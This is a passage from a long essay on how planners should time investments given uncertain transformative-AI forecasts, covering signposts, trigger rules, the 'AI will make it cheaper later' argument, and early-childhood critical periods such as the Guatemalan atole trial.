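After seven uneventful years the planner can rule out every date up to then. Dividing by the probability of getting that far leaves (7 / *t*)^*α*, which is the same curve with 7 in place of 3. Half the remaining probability now lies beyond 7 × 7/3, or 16.3 years from the start, so the median remaining wait is 9.3 years. It was seven years when she began. Her 80% range, which ran from 3.4 to 50 years ahead, now runs from about 1 to 110. Her chance of seeing transformative AI within the next five years is 36%, against 34% at the start. (The variance of this particular distribution is infinite, so she can apply the variance formula only to the probability of arrival by a set date.)

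Ord thinks the uncertainty about AI timelines is very unlikely to resolve until the events are upon us, when only knee-jerk responses will be possible. He compares a minister who picks a convenient timeline to a mayor who hears that the volcano next to the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. His warning is meant for people who need to prepare for AI itself, and it is hard to rebut in their case. It applies less to a city with an old water plant, which loses little if it learns the timeline late.

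Others expect much of the question to be settled by about 2030. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, has argued that either AI will become extremely capable by around then or progress will slow. Companies have improved AI partly by spending more each year on chips, electricity and staff, and they cannot keep that up indefinitely. If the cost of a training run tripled every year, a $10 billion run would become an $810 billion one after four years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) also expected growth in training compute and research staff to slow, before counting any help from AI itself.

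If they are right, we learn much more from years that pass without transformative AI. Suppose, with invented figures, that transformative AI has a 15% chance of arriving in each of the four years to the end of 2030 and a 3% chance in each year after that, provided it hasn't already arrived. The median wait at the start is 5.4 years. If it hasn't arrived by the end of 2030, the median wait from then is almost 23 years, and the chance of arrival within the next five years has dropped from 49% to 14%.

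The disagreement is about whether AI can make up for the money and chips that companies will no longer be able to add. METR's evidence slightly favors Ord. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR saw no sign of major limits in algorithms, computing power or data over the next twelve months. But it also reported that its understanding of those limits had changed several times during the study and that it had no confidence in the conclusion. If faster research keeps pushing the limits back, planners will learn little from 2030. Even so, 2030 will probably be more informative than most years, because tripling a budget gets harder each time and a slowdown in spending would be easy to see.

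A slowdown in AI progress would still leave the arrival date very uncertain, anywhere from fifteen years to a century away. For many investments that doesn't matter, because only the risk of early arrival makes waiting worthwhile, and in the worked example fifteen years was late enough for the planner to invest at once. So even if Ord is right that nobody will know the date until it is close, a city could still gain by waiting if forecasters can tell it by 2030 that arrival within the next fifteen years is unlikely.

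### Signposts

A signpost is an observable event or measurement, chosen in advance, that would justify changing a plan. A good signpost gives early warning, tracks what the planner cares about, and is measured regularly by someone with no stake in the result.

METR's time horizon is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would take. In April the AI Futures Project's forecasters thought it was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives a horizon of four hours at 80% success for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from early 2026. How much warning this trend gives depends on the horizon an automated coder would need. Kokotajlo now thinks it is about one working year, or roughly 2,000 hours. That is nine more doublings, or three years at four months each. In an earlier version of the model,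 Lifland required 125 working years, which would take sixteen doublings, or more than five years. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the method has "huge weaknesses", including that perhaps no finite horizon corresponds to an automated coder.

METR regards time-horizon estimates above 16 hours as unreliable with its current set of tasks, so a plan that changes when the estimate reaches a working week might never change, however capable the models become.

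Horizons measured on tests may be a poor guide to horizons at work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the 50% horizon is about 20 times longer than METR's on software tasks whose results are easy and inexpensive to check, and two or three times shorter on tasks picked at random inside AI companies. Naam found a far bigger shortfall. He calculates that on real internal work, AI manages tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google with 80% success, while extrapolations from benchmarks imply horizons 33 and 41 times as long. If both kinds of horizon doubled every four months, a 33-fold gap would put real work about twenty months behind the tests. Naam thinks the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations did. The Redwood article suggested that the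 gap wasn't growing quickly. The two used different success rates, which may explain some of the disagreement.

**Laboratories' measures of automated research** are the signal closest to the start of the process, because AI that speeds up AI research would probably come before most of the wider effects. They also cover models that the public hasn't seen. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi points out that someone who looked only at released models could still argue that the pace of progress had hardly changed, apart from one jump at Mythos.

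METR based its estimate mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed around 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though with great uncertainty. It also warned that the index favors tasks that are easy to check, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster. In polls, staff put their productivity at about 12 times its usual level, but METR thought the polls were very weak evidence. People answered with little effort, and employees feeling 12 times as productive doesn't mean the company is moving 12 times as fast.

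Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic could redact anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. He agreed that AI is speeding up research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much". The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whose analysis Naam cites, think faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. METR was confident that Anthropic had not been scaling up training compute any faster. Both could be right if the extra money went to experiments and staff instead of bigger training runs.

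A small error in the estimate of how much AI speeds up coders greatly changes the projected date of an automated coder. Kokotajlo estimated in August that AI made coders twice as productive, that the gain above 1 was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to a factor of about 20. On those figures, the gain grows from 1 to 19 in about 21 months, reaching the threshold in spring 2028. Anthropic's staff had put the factor at 4 in April, and starting from 4 instead of 2 moves the date to autumn 2027. Starting from 1.04, which Kokotajlo treated as roughly a lower bound based on a METR experiment, moves it to spring 2030. The signal therefore gives between one and four years of warning, and nobody outside the companies can tell where in that range the true figure lies.

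*AI #197*, by thezvi, mentions another measure proposed by OpenAI, the perplexity of its base models over time. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, in this case before any further training. A company could publish a long series of these figures without revealing much else, but it is harder to estimate how much sooner a given fall in perplexity would bring any economic change.

Revenue is harder to inflate than a test score, and public companies have to publish audited accounts, as Anthropic will if its planned stock-market listing goes ahead. The AI Futures Project found that the leading developer's revenue had grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. It then guessed what revenue would accompany an automated coder and extrapolated to that level. Revenue can mislead because it also depends on prices, profit margins and how much computing power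 a company uses to serve customers instead of training models. It probably lags new capabilities by some months, since customers first have to find uses for them.

Extrapolations from time horizons, coding gains and revenue gave similar dates in August, which somewhat encouraged the forecasters, though they admitted that they might unconsciously have chosen figures that confirmed what they already believed. Signals that should agree sometimes don't, and in 2026 progress was behind or ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario depending on the measure. Early in the year, according to Second Thoughts, the gain from using AI in AI research was at 17% of its predicted level, while revenue was at 80% and later overtook the prediction. Lifland and Kokotajlo put overall progress at 65% of the scenario's pace in February and about 75% in July. By November, on METR's figures, AI's contribution to the speed of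 research was five months ahead of the scenario.

**Economy-wide productivity.** National statistics offices, which have no stake in AI, measure output per hour worked. This also bears more directly than METR's measurements on the future wages of a child who gets extra food today, or on the value of a college. But it gives almost no warning, so it is more useful for confirming a change than for predicting one. Suppose productivity normally grows 1.5% a year, with a standard deviation of one percentage point. If AI added half a point to yearly growth, it would take about sixteen years of data for the average to be two standard errors above the old rate. If AI doubled growth to 3%, two years would be enough, but the change would already be well under way. Productivity can also rise in a recession, when firms lay off their least productive workers.

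### Choosing which questions to watch

The Forecasting Research Institute has a way of ranking possible signposts. Its researchers ask people who know the subject what they would need to see to change their minds about AI and turn the answers into precise questions. Skilled forecasters then estimate how likely each answer is and what they would believe after each one. The best question is the one whose answer would change their forecasts most, on average. The variance formula gives a simple way to do the sum. If the answer is yes with probability *q*, and the forecaster would then put the chance of transformative AI at *p*₁ after a yes and *p*₀ after a no, the variance that she expects the question to remove is

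*q*(1 − *q*)(*p*₁ − *p*₀)²

Suppose a forecaster gives transformative AI a 40% chance of arriving by 2035. She is 95% sure that a model will pass a well-known exam next year. A pass would raise her estimate to 41%, and a failure would lower it to 21%. She also sees a 40% chance that the biggest AI companies will cut their spending in 2028, which would lower her estimate to 25%, while continued growth would raise it to 50%. A failed exam would move her estimate the most, by 19 points, compared with 15 or 10 for the spending outcomes. But a failure is unlikely, so learning the exam result would reduce the variance of her forecast by only 0.0019 on average. Learning what happens to spending would reduce it by 0.015, so she should follow spending more closely.

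The method depends on people being able to say what they would believe if an event happened and what they would believe if it didn't, and only one of those answers will ever be tested. AI systems can now produce many such estimates cheaply. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI forecasters match or beat the best people on ordinary questions, but the Institute found about a year earlier that they did significantly worse on conditional ones. The essay also notes that conditional forecasts don't show cause and effect. That is less of a problem for a signpost than for a policy, because a planner can ask what a budget cut implies about AI without knowing whether forcing a company to cut its budget would delay anything.

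### Writing a trigger in advance

A trigger commits a planner in advance to changing her plan if certain news arrives. She makes that commitment when she has less reason to explain the news away. The trigger needs a threshold, a date, an action and some protection against false alarms.

Vague forecasts make poor thresholds. Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the company some credit for making a prediction at all, but restates it more precisely so that events could prove it true or false. The writer also wished that Anthropic had predicted what would happen along the way. A usable threshold names the measurement, the organisation that publishes it and the version. In 2026 METR moved to a new version of its time-horizon suite, which showed a faster trend than the old one, and this was one reason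 for the April revision. A trigger defined only as "METR's doubling time" could have gone off because METR had changed the test.

The town in the previous section, which was choosing between a college for clerical workers and one for nurses, might write this plan. Each June until 2030, the council checks two figures: the number of clerical jobs in the region, from the national statistics office, and the length of the ordinary internal tasks that AI completes at two named companies, as confirmed by an outside evaluator. If clerical jobs have fallen by 10% in two years and the confirmed task length has passed a full working day, the council builds the nursing college. If neither has happened by June 2030, it builds the clerical college. If only one has happened, it builds the classrooms that either college would need and looks again in a year. The council needs the 2030 date because the expected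 wait keeps growing on the Pareto forecast, so a town that held out for certainty might never build.

Requiring two signals before changing plans reduces false alarms but misses more real arrivals. Suppose transformative AI has a 20% chance of arriving within five years, and a signal appears in 80% of the cases where it is coming and 20% of those where it isn't. When the signal appears, the chance that AI is coming rises only to 50%. Waiting for a second, independent signal raises the chance to 80%, but the planner will then miss 36% of real arrivals instead of 20%. In practice, signals are rarely independent. In November, for example, Lifland and colleagues ran several simple extrapolations and got dates between July 2027 and the middle of 2028, but much of that agreement comes from Anthropic's own figures.

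How strict a trigger should be depends on how much harm a mistake would do. In the worked example, the planner lost more than four times as much by investing just before AI arrived as by waiting needlessly. A trigger for delaying investment another year can therefore be sensitive, even if it sometimes goes off by mistake. A trigger for cancelling a feeding programme should be much stricter, because nobody can make up the missed year if the trigger went off by mistake.

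## The argument that advanced AI will make most problems cheaper to solve later

The planner in the worked example waited because she would know more later. People who expect transformative AI soon often give another reason to wait, which is that the work itself will get cheaper. This reason would hold even if she learned nothing. If AI could find a vaccine in two years that would take human researchers twenty, a charity that funds the twenty years of research now is paying far too much. People in effective altruism make this argument about factory farming, poverty and most other causes, usually by claiming that AI will solve the problem anyway.

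The full argument has four premises:

1. Transformative AI will arrive soon enough to help.
2. It will greatly cut the cost of solving the problem.
3. People will then put the solution to use.
4. Waiting does little harm in the meantime.

A planner who accepts all four premises should keep her money for now. Each premise is true of some problems, but she needs all four to be true of the same problem. Suppose she gives AI an 80% chance of arriving in time, an 80% chance of cutting the cost if it does arrive, and an 80% chance that people use the result if the cost falls. The chance of all three happening is only 51%, and that doesn't account for the harm done while she waits.

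The previous section covered forecasts of when AI will arrive. How fast costs must fall to make waiting worthwhile can be calculated, and the calculation differs between projects where only the finishing date matters and projects that bring benefits every year.

### Jobs that finish sooner if they start later

Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, a 1999 paper that took them two days to write, considered researchers with a long calculation to run and a fixed sum to spend on a computer. They assumed that the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months. If the calculation would take *N* months on today's machine, and the researchers wait *s* months before buying one, the number of months until they finish is

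*s* + *N* × 2^(−*s*/18)

Each month of waiting shortens the calculation by about 3.9%. Waiting saves time only if the calculation would take longer than 18/ln 2 months, or about 26, so shorter ones should start at once. For a longer job that would take *N* months if started now, the best wait is 26 × ln(*N*/26) months, after which the calculation always takes 26 months. In the paper's example, researchers with a 41.2-month job take a year off, buy a faster computer and finish 3.25 months ahead of colleagues who started immediately. A ten-year job should wait 40 months, and would be done in five and a half years, including the wait.

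Space travel raises the same question over centuries. Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel*, described an "incentive trap" in which a civilisation keeps putting off a voyage because it expects later, faster ships to overtake any it sends now. But he found that ships leaving at a certain time arrive before all others, because the journey eventually becomes so short that waiting for a faster ship takes longer than the time its extra speed would save.

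The best departure date depends heavily on how fast ships improve. According to Heller (2017), in *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel*, Kennedy assumed that speeds grow 1.4% a year, which put the earliest possible arrival at Barnard's Star, about six light years away, 712 years after 2006. Heller measured the growth in vehicle speeds from an 1804 steam locomotive to the Voyager 1 probe and got 4.72% a year, a doubling every fifteen years. At that rate, a voyage that would take 100 years with today's technology should wait 33 years and would arrive 55 years from now, while a voyage of less than about 22 years should leave now. A 50-year voyage should wait 18 years at Heller's rate, but should leave at once if speeds grow only 1.4% a year.

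Waiting can also backfire if progress slows. *Simulations* (2012) repeats the computing rule but warns that Moore's law, the trend behind the 18-month doubling, is only an extrapolation and will fail at some point. According to the Simons Foundation's *A Reckoning for Moore's Law* (2020), the easy gains were beginning to run out around the turn of the millennium, roughly when Gottbrath and colleagues wrote their paper. If computing power had doubled every 36 months instead of every 18, the researchers who took a year off would have finished 3.5 months late instead of 3.25 months early. Kennedy thought it irrational to stay at home for fear of being overtaken, because if growth rates change, the people who left early may have been right.

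Companies that train AI models face the same choice, since a training run that starts later with better chips and methods will overtake a very long one. The research group Epoch AI estimated that the longest run worth starting is 8.6 months, with a range of 6.1 to 14.2, if hardware and software keep improving at their historic rates. If only hardware improved, at the rate Epoch AI used in an earlier analysis, the limit would be about three and a half years.

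### When falling costs justify a year's delay

A half-finished calculation is usually worth nothing, and so is a probe that hasn't arrived. Most long-term investments pay something each year, and the owner loses those payments by waiting. Suppose that a project costs *C* and brings a benefit of *b* at the end of every year after it starts. Delaying by a year loses the owner one payment of *b*. In return she keeps a year's interest on *C* at rate *r*, and if the cost falls by a share *g* each year, she also pays *gC* less. A year's delay is therefore worthwhile only while

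*b* < *C* × (*r* + *g*)

At 3% interest, with costs falling 20% a year, a project costing 100 should wait unless it yields more than 23 a year. If costs aren't falling, the threshold is only 3. Lapeyre and Quinet (2017) derived a similar rule for public investment, in which the government should start once the first year's benefit divided by the cost passes a threshold. Their threshold also depends on how unpredictable the quantities in the model are. They assumed these quantities move randomly around a steady trend, which they admit is crude.

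A project that yields 10 a year should wait four years, until its cost has fallen to 41, which would raise its net present value from 233 to 260. If the cost never falls and the planner waits four years anyway, she loses 26, about as much as she hoped to gain. She loses only 7 if she checks the cost after a year and goes ahead because it hasn't fallen. Waiting a year to check is therefore worthwhile if the chance of the expected fall is more than about 20%.

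AI might also cut costs in one jump instead of steadily. If AI has a probability *h* of arriving each year and would cut the cost by a share *c*, then *h* × *c* replaces *g*. On Ord's timelines, *h* is about 4.4%. If AI's arrival would cut a project's cost by 80%, the expected fall is 3.5% a year, and a project costing 100 should wait only if it yields less than 6.5 a year. The threshold of 23 would require a one-in-four chance of AI arriving each year. A planner could defend that chance on timelines as short as those of Lifland and colleagues, but not on Ord's.

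The rule assumes that starting a year late loses the first year's benefit and adds nothing at the end. But the city's water plant will last forty years whenever it is built, so starting a year late also adds a year of savings at the end. Waiting is then better even if construction costs fall by only half a percent a year. Given Ord's odds, AI would have to make construction only about 11% cheaper to justify waiting until the old plant can no longer run safely.

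Cheap life-saving programmes are far above the threshold. Suppose, again with invented figures, that $5,000 spent on bednets saves one child's life over the three years a net lasts, and that the government values saving a life at $100,000. Every $100 spent then brings a benefit worth $667 a year, compared with a threshold of $23. Even if the government knew that nets would be free next year, the threshold would rise only to $103, because a year's delay can't save more than the whole cost plus a year's interest. No expected fall in price could therefore justify waiting to buy the nets.

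A donor with a fixed sum could save the money and spend it later. If nets cost 20% less next year, her $5,000 with interest would protect 29% more children, though not the same children. But most of the cost of a net programme is for materials, transport and the people who hand out the nets, and AI is unlikely to make those 20% cheaper every year. The more completely she expects AI to solve malaria, the less reason she has to save for nets, because nobody would need them if the disease were gone.

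### How much of the cost AI can remove

The best reason to expect costs to fall steeply is that the supply of thinking is growing very fast. In Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse estimate that human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the research effort AI can supply would grow about 25-fold a year on current trends. They expect a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years once AI's contribution rivals that of people. The price of AI has also fallen quickly, from $20 per million tokens (the chunks of text that models process) for GPT-3.5 in late 2022 to about $0.04 for a better model less than three years later. If the price falls tenfold each year, the computing rule gives a limit of 12/ln 10, or about five months, for a job made up entirely of AI work, and any longer job should wait.

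That price is for a fixed level of ability, however, and the best models may not keep getting cheaper for everyone who wants them. In May 2026 Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* estimated that demand for tokens was growing much faster than supply. Supply was growing quickly too. In November Epoch AI reported that the capacity to run AI agents had increased 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing capacity overall. A charity that waits for cheap AI labor may have to bid against software companies for it.

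AI labor is also only part of what most projects cost, so cheaper AI justifies only one short delay for projects with large physical costs. Suppose a project costs 100, of which 40 pays for desk work that AI can do and 60 pays for land, materials and staff on site. If the price of the desk work falls tenfold each year, the project will cost 64 next year, 60.4 the year after and almost exactly 60 from then on. By the cost rule, waiting the first year is worthwhile if the project yields less than 39 a year, but waiting the second year is worthwhile only if it yields less than 5.5. A project that yields 10 a year should therefore wait one year and then start, even though AI will keep getting cheaper.

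MacAskill and Moorhouse expect progress to speed up most in mathematics, computer science and computational biology, and less where experiments are slow or expensive, as in drug development. Yet their example of work that can wait also comes from medicine. They argue that if AI soon makes drug discovery much faster, paying people to search by hand for potential drugs today has limited value, because their results will matter only until AI finds far more. Both points can be right, because AI can propose compounds quickly but testing them in patients still takes months or years. A funder could reasonably postpone screening compounds and still start preparing the clinics and trained staff that trials will need.

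Some kinds of research are less likely to get cheaper than others. According to Rethink Priorities' *What Do Increasing AI Capabilities Mean For Global Health and Development?* (2026), neglected tropical diseases account for roughly 12% of the world's disease burden but less than 1% of research spending. AI could speed up the development of vaccines and treatments, which has historically taken decades, but development will continue to favor diseases with paying customers unless governments and donors subsidise work on the others. Rethink Priorities still describes faster timelines for these diseases as a possibility. They are a reasonable hope, but planners can't yet use them to estimate how much costs will fall each year.

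AI could raise the cost of solving some problems, because opponents will have it too. Meat companies will use it to make factory farms more efficient and to protect their business while their critics use it to develop substitutes, whereas work against malaria faces no such opposition. Rethink Priorities similarly argues that AI makes it cheaper for governments to watch citizens and control what they read, so reform in authoritarian countries may be harder in ten years than it is now. When costs rise, *g* in the cost rule is negative. If the cost of a campaign rises by more than the interest rate each year, money saved for it will buy less later, so anyone who will ever want to run it should run it now.

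### Getting the solution into use

A cheap solution doesn't help until people use it, and that usually depends on money, law, politics and custom as well as invention. Suppose a new treatment has a 20% chance of working, a 60% chance of getting funded if it works and a 60% chance of reaching patients if it is funded. Its overall chance of success is about 7%. If AI raises the chance that the treatment works to 90%, the overall chance rises only to about 32%.

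Better technology can make the other work more valuable. With the same figures, raising the chance of reaching patients from 60% to 70% adds 1.2 percentage points to the chance of success before AI and 5.4 points afterwards. If it takes ten years to build clinics and train health workers, a government that expects AI to find the treatment in ten years has a reason to start building now.

Inventing a solution does not ensure that people can use it. Effective HIV drugs exist, but some patients lost access to them when the United States cut foreign aid in 2025. Rethink Priorities found that trust, aversion to risk and failures in local markets have held back new farming technology for decades, and expects advice from AI to meet the same resistance. M-Pesa, a mobile-money service in East Africa, spread widely and reduced poverty, but the evidence that mobile money made whole economies more productive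 is much weaker. Cheap tools can help a lot where farmers mainly lack information. Text-message weather services, for example, raised yields by up to 66% in sub-Saharan Africa. AI therefore seems most likely to help quickly with problems caused by a lack of knowledge, and will probably take much longer to help with those caused by a lack of roads or honest officials.

Factory farming has both kinds of barrier. If AI designs a cheap way to grow meat without animals, building enough plants may take only a few years, because investors can build many at once. It's harder to predict whether people will eat the meat or legislators will let companies sell it. A big enough price difference might change habits quickly, but nobody has good evidence either way. In the meantime, campaigns to improve farm conditions would help animals, and so would work to keep the law from blocking the new product.

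Expecting better AI can itself delay its use. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models a company that can install an AI system now, run a small trial or wait, and finds what it calls the AI waiting paradox: faster expected progress can make AI more attractive and full installation today less attractive. Let *k* be the company's present ability to make use of AI, *d* the extra ability it would gain by installing a system now, *ρ* the share of later improvements that the installed system could absorb, and *q* the chance that adopting AI later will be worthwhile. Faster progress then favors waiting whenever

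*k* × *q* > *ρ* × (*k* + *d*)

If *k* is 1, *d* is 0.5 and the system could absorb 40% of later improvements, faster progress favors waiting as long as *q* is above 60%. If the system could absorb 80%, faster progress never favors waiting. The paradox is "not an argument for delay in general", and a trial that teaches staff skills they can use with later systems may be better than either committing now or waiting. But if enough companies and hospitals put off adopting systems that are hard to upgrade, the cheap solutions that the argument depends on will arrive late.

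### Problems that come before the help does

MacAskill and Moorhouse considered the strongest version of the argument for waiting, which is that, among the dangers and opportunities of AI itself, we should work only on making superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) safe. If superintelligence turns out hostile, the argument goes, nothing else we prepared will matter, and if it shares our aims, it can deal with the remaining problems better than we can. They agree that some problems can wait. Nanotechnology will probably come late enough that preparing for it now has limited value, though they would like a few people to develop expertise in it. But they give four kinds of case in which waiting is a mistake.

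Some problems arise before the AI that could solve them. AI may flood public debate with persuasive falsehoods before any AI can competently govern that use. A small group could also use moderately capable AI to take over a country, and it would then be too late for a better AI to restore the balance of power, since the same group would control it.

Other opportunities close early. Governments are now setting norms on autonomous weapons that could affect how many drones countries build later. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on outer space by around 2027, and noted that the last significant one had remained almost unchanged for nearly sixty years.

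Time lags are a third reason to start early. Treaties and institutions take years to negotiate, and AI may not speed up negotiations much. People also need time to learn, and those who will make decisions when superintelligence arrives may already be in office, since politicians and chief executives typically serve for several years. This exception also applies outside AI policy. A country that will need more nurses in ten years has to open training places well before then, whatever AI does for diagnosis.

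Finally, some deals are possible only while nobody knows who will get superintelligence first. The United States and China could each promise that, if it gets there first, it will respect the other's sovereignty and share the gains. Both might prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's resources to a 20% chance of all of them, because the first fifth is worth far more to a country than the last. Once one country has superintelligence, it no longer has a reason to agree. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that such a deal is possible "in principle at least", but later in the paper they say that making these commitments credible is very challenging. A promise that the winner could break may be worth little, which makes this the weakest of their four cases.

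They also argue that work done now could make AI's help available sooner. In 2025, civil servants in the United States and Britain who handled sensitive matters couldn't easily use the best public models. New procurement rules, or better data for training AI on a particular problem, might bring useful help a few months earlier, which could matter a lot if events are moving quickly. In this case, expecting AI to solve a problem is a reason to spend money on it now.

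### Research that can wait

Some AI strategy researchers have applied the argument to their own field. They have more open questions than people to work on them, and they expect AI to multiply their research capacity a hundredfold, perhaps in about five years, though it could take from one and a half to fifteen. Work that takes five years at today's pace would then take about eighteen days. Extra research today is therefore worth little unless it informs a decision people must make before then, or helps AI systems start doing this research sooner or do it better.

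They would wait until AI can help before working out the details of how to divide up galaxies or what laws should govern superintelligent agents. For now, they would work on questions such as which abilities AI will develop first, and which checks on government power will stop working as officials hand tasks to AI. They would also keep working on basic concepts, partly because AI may learn to answer questions within an existing framework before it can invent a better one, and partly because some thinking takes years however many people are doing it. Since they could be wrong about which questions can wait, they recommend a brief first attempt even at the ones they postpone.

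Labeling each decision separately, instead of whole topics, removes much of the conflict this may seem to have with MacAskill and Moorhouse, who want people to start work now on space governance and the rights of digital minds. A government about to negotiate a space treaty needs a position before the talks begin, while the question of who should own distant stars can stay open for decades. The two views still differ on what to assume when nobody is sure. The strategy researchers would postpone any question about the later stages of AI unless someone gives a reason to hurry. That is risky when the reason is a treaty negotiation that few people have noticed.

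*Academia x Industry* (2026) gives chip designers similar advice. It recommends that they work out which AI tools and innovations will appear anyway, reuse them and concentrate on harder long-term problems, because otherwise many groups will make the same discoveries at the same time. This is sensible for a single laboratory, but if every laboratory leaves a tool to the others, nobody will build it.

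A calculation about research capacity also applies only to questions that more thinking can answer. If nobody counts the fish in a river in 2027, later thinking can't show how many there were. Someone studying how farmed chickens get foot sores may also need to observe the chickens directly. An AI could analyse records of these observations almost for free, which makes it more valuable to collect them now and less valuable to analyse them now.

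### The same argument applied to AI safety

People who use this argument to dismiss work on poverty or animal welfare usually want the money to go to AI safety. But if well-behaved AI will solve most problems, it could presumably also solve many of the later problems of AI safety, and more cheaply than human researchers can now. A planner might reject that reasoning for safety research because the danger may arrive before well-behaved AI does, or because somebody has to build that AI. She has then accepted that the argument needs checking case by case, and she should check it as carefully for malaria.

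A funder may still decide that AI safety deserves the money because more is at stake. That claim about importance could be true even if AI leaves the value of a malaria programme unchanged. In a more moderate version of the original argument, the prospect of AI cuts the expected value of other work by half, or by 90%, without making it useless. That could justify moving a lot of money, but no single percentage will fit all causes, because AI may raise the value of some projects, such as controls on the ingredients of biological weapons.

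*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models the timing of safety research. A developer can use a twelve-month lead to pause and move its research computing to safety, and during the pause its safety knowledge grows 2.16 times as fast as usual. If the pause starts later, stronger models can make the research more productive, and the findings have less time to go out of date. But more of AI development then happens without the protection of that research. In the model, a pause that begins once the company has an automated coder cuts the chance of catastrophe by 60 percentage points, to 15%. No later start reduces the risk more, even if the productivity of safety research triples over the period of rapid progress. The percentages depend on the model's assumptions, and its comparison of start dates leaves out any contribution safety research makes to AI capabilities.

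In the model, waiting is better only when stronger AI makes the research more productive and knowledge gained early would have faded by the time anyone needed it. A map of which villages have the most malaria goes out of date within a few years, so a health ministry that won't act on it until 2032 should wait and let AI help draw it. Ordinary research often meets only the first condition. A recording of a language's last speakers will be as useful in 2050 as it is now, and software can't transcribe it cheaply later unless someone has made the recording.

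## Early childhood: interventions that work only at certain ages

Nobody can go back and help a child at age one, just as nobody can record a language after its last speakers die, but a child who misses out at one may still benefit from help at four. Whether a programme can wait depends on how much of its benefit remains for a child who starts late, which differs greatly between an eye operation and a weekly home visit.

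### Periods that close and periods that fade

Biologists distinguish critical periods from sensitive ones. In a critical period, part of the body needs a certain input to develop normally, and getting it later can't make up for missing it. In a sensitive period, the input has its largest effect, which then declines with age but doesn't disappear.

Vision is the clearest case of a critical period. In the 1960s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel sewed one eye shut in young kittens for a few months. When they reopened it, the eye worked, but few cells in the visual part of the brain still responded to it. Closing an adult cat's eye had no such effect. Signals from the two eyes compete for space in a young brain, and an eye that sends no signal loses its share.

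Babies born with a cataract, a clouding of the lens, are in much the same position as the kittens. If the cataract is dense and in one eye, surgeons aim to remove it by about six weeks of age, because the child is otherwise unlikely ever to see well with that eye. Someone who develops a cataract at seventy can wait years for the operation and still get her sight back. Surgery can still help some children who miss the infant deadline. Surgeons in India have operated on children and teenagers who had been blind since birth, and many learned to recognise objects, though their sight stayed blurred.

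There is more time to treat deafness. A cochlear implant turns sound into electrical signals and sends them to the hearing nerve. Children born deaf who get one before about age three and a half usually develop normal brain responses to sound, while those who get one after about age seven usually don't. Adults who went deaf after learning to talk can do well with an implant decades later, because their brains have already learned to interpret speech.

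Some interventions have to begin before birth. The body needs iodine to make thyroid hormone, which guides the growth of the foetal brain. A severe shortage in pregnancy can cause a lasting intellectual disability that iodine after birth doesn't reverse. The mother of a baby due in the summer of 2028 needs to have iodised salt by the autumn of 2027.

Lead harms people of any age, but toddlers put their hands in their mouths and absorb a much larger share of the lead they swallow than adults do. Drugs can lower blood lead in toddlers, but treated toddlers have not done better on later tests. Only prevention has worked, so old paint and polluted soil harm another group of children each year they stay in place.

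Food matters most while the brain and body are growing fastest. According to *Influence of enhanced nutrition and psychosocial stimulation in early childhood*, the Guatemalan trial began partly because researchers feared that a lack of protein was holding back brain growth and the formation of myelin, the fatty coating that speeds nerve signals. *Can Children Catch up from the Consequences of Undernourishment?* explains that gaps between children are also likely to widen with age, because each mental skill builds on earlier ones. A child who hasn't learned to read, for example, will struggle in most other subjects.

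### Guatemala: feeding before and after age three

The researchers picked four Guatemalan villages out of 300 and randomly assigned two to receive atole, a drink with protein. At the start, about 45% of three-year-olds in all four villages were severely stunted. By the end, the share was below 20% in the atole villages and unchanged in the others. The drink sped up growth only in the first three years of life.

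The 46% wage gain for men is less certain than it looks. Four villages are too few for a comparison between villages, so Hoddinott and colleagues compared individuals, using a sample of 602 men, 49% of the boys who originally took part. Men whose village offered a drink before they were two earned an average of $1.45 an hour in the atole villages and $1.27 in the others. The remaining men, who were mostly older, averaged $1.55 and $1.52. The gap was therefore only 15 cents wider for those who could have had atole as infants. It grows to 67 cents after adjustment for age, parents' schooling, changes in the villages and other factors. Some adjustment is justified, since parents in the atole villages had less schooling, but a result that depends so heavily on it could easily be too large. The estimated gain in yearly income was $870, with a confidence interval from a loss of $216 to a gain of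 $1,955.

The wage figures don't prove that atole stops working after age three, either. Atole between the ages of three and six raised wages by an estimated 22 cents an hour, with an interval from −29 to 72 cents. That interval includes both zero and the estimated gain from atole before three. If the two estimates were independent, they would be only about 1.2 standard errors apart. The case for a deadline near three rests more on the growth measurements than on the wages.

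We can't tell which part of the first three years matters most, because many of the children had atole throughout. *The economic consequences of selected maternal and early childhood nutrition interventions* found the greatest returns when feeding also covered pregnancy. But *Supplemental feeding during pregnancy compared with maternal supplementation during lactation* found no difference in children's schooling or cognitive development by late adolescence, whether their mothers got extra food while pregnant or while breastfeeding.

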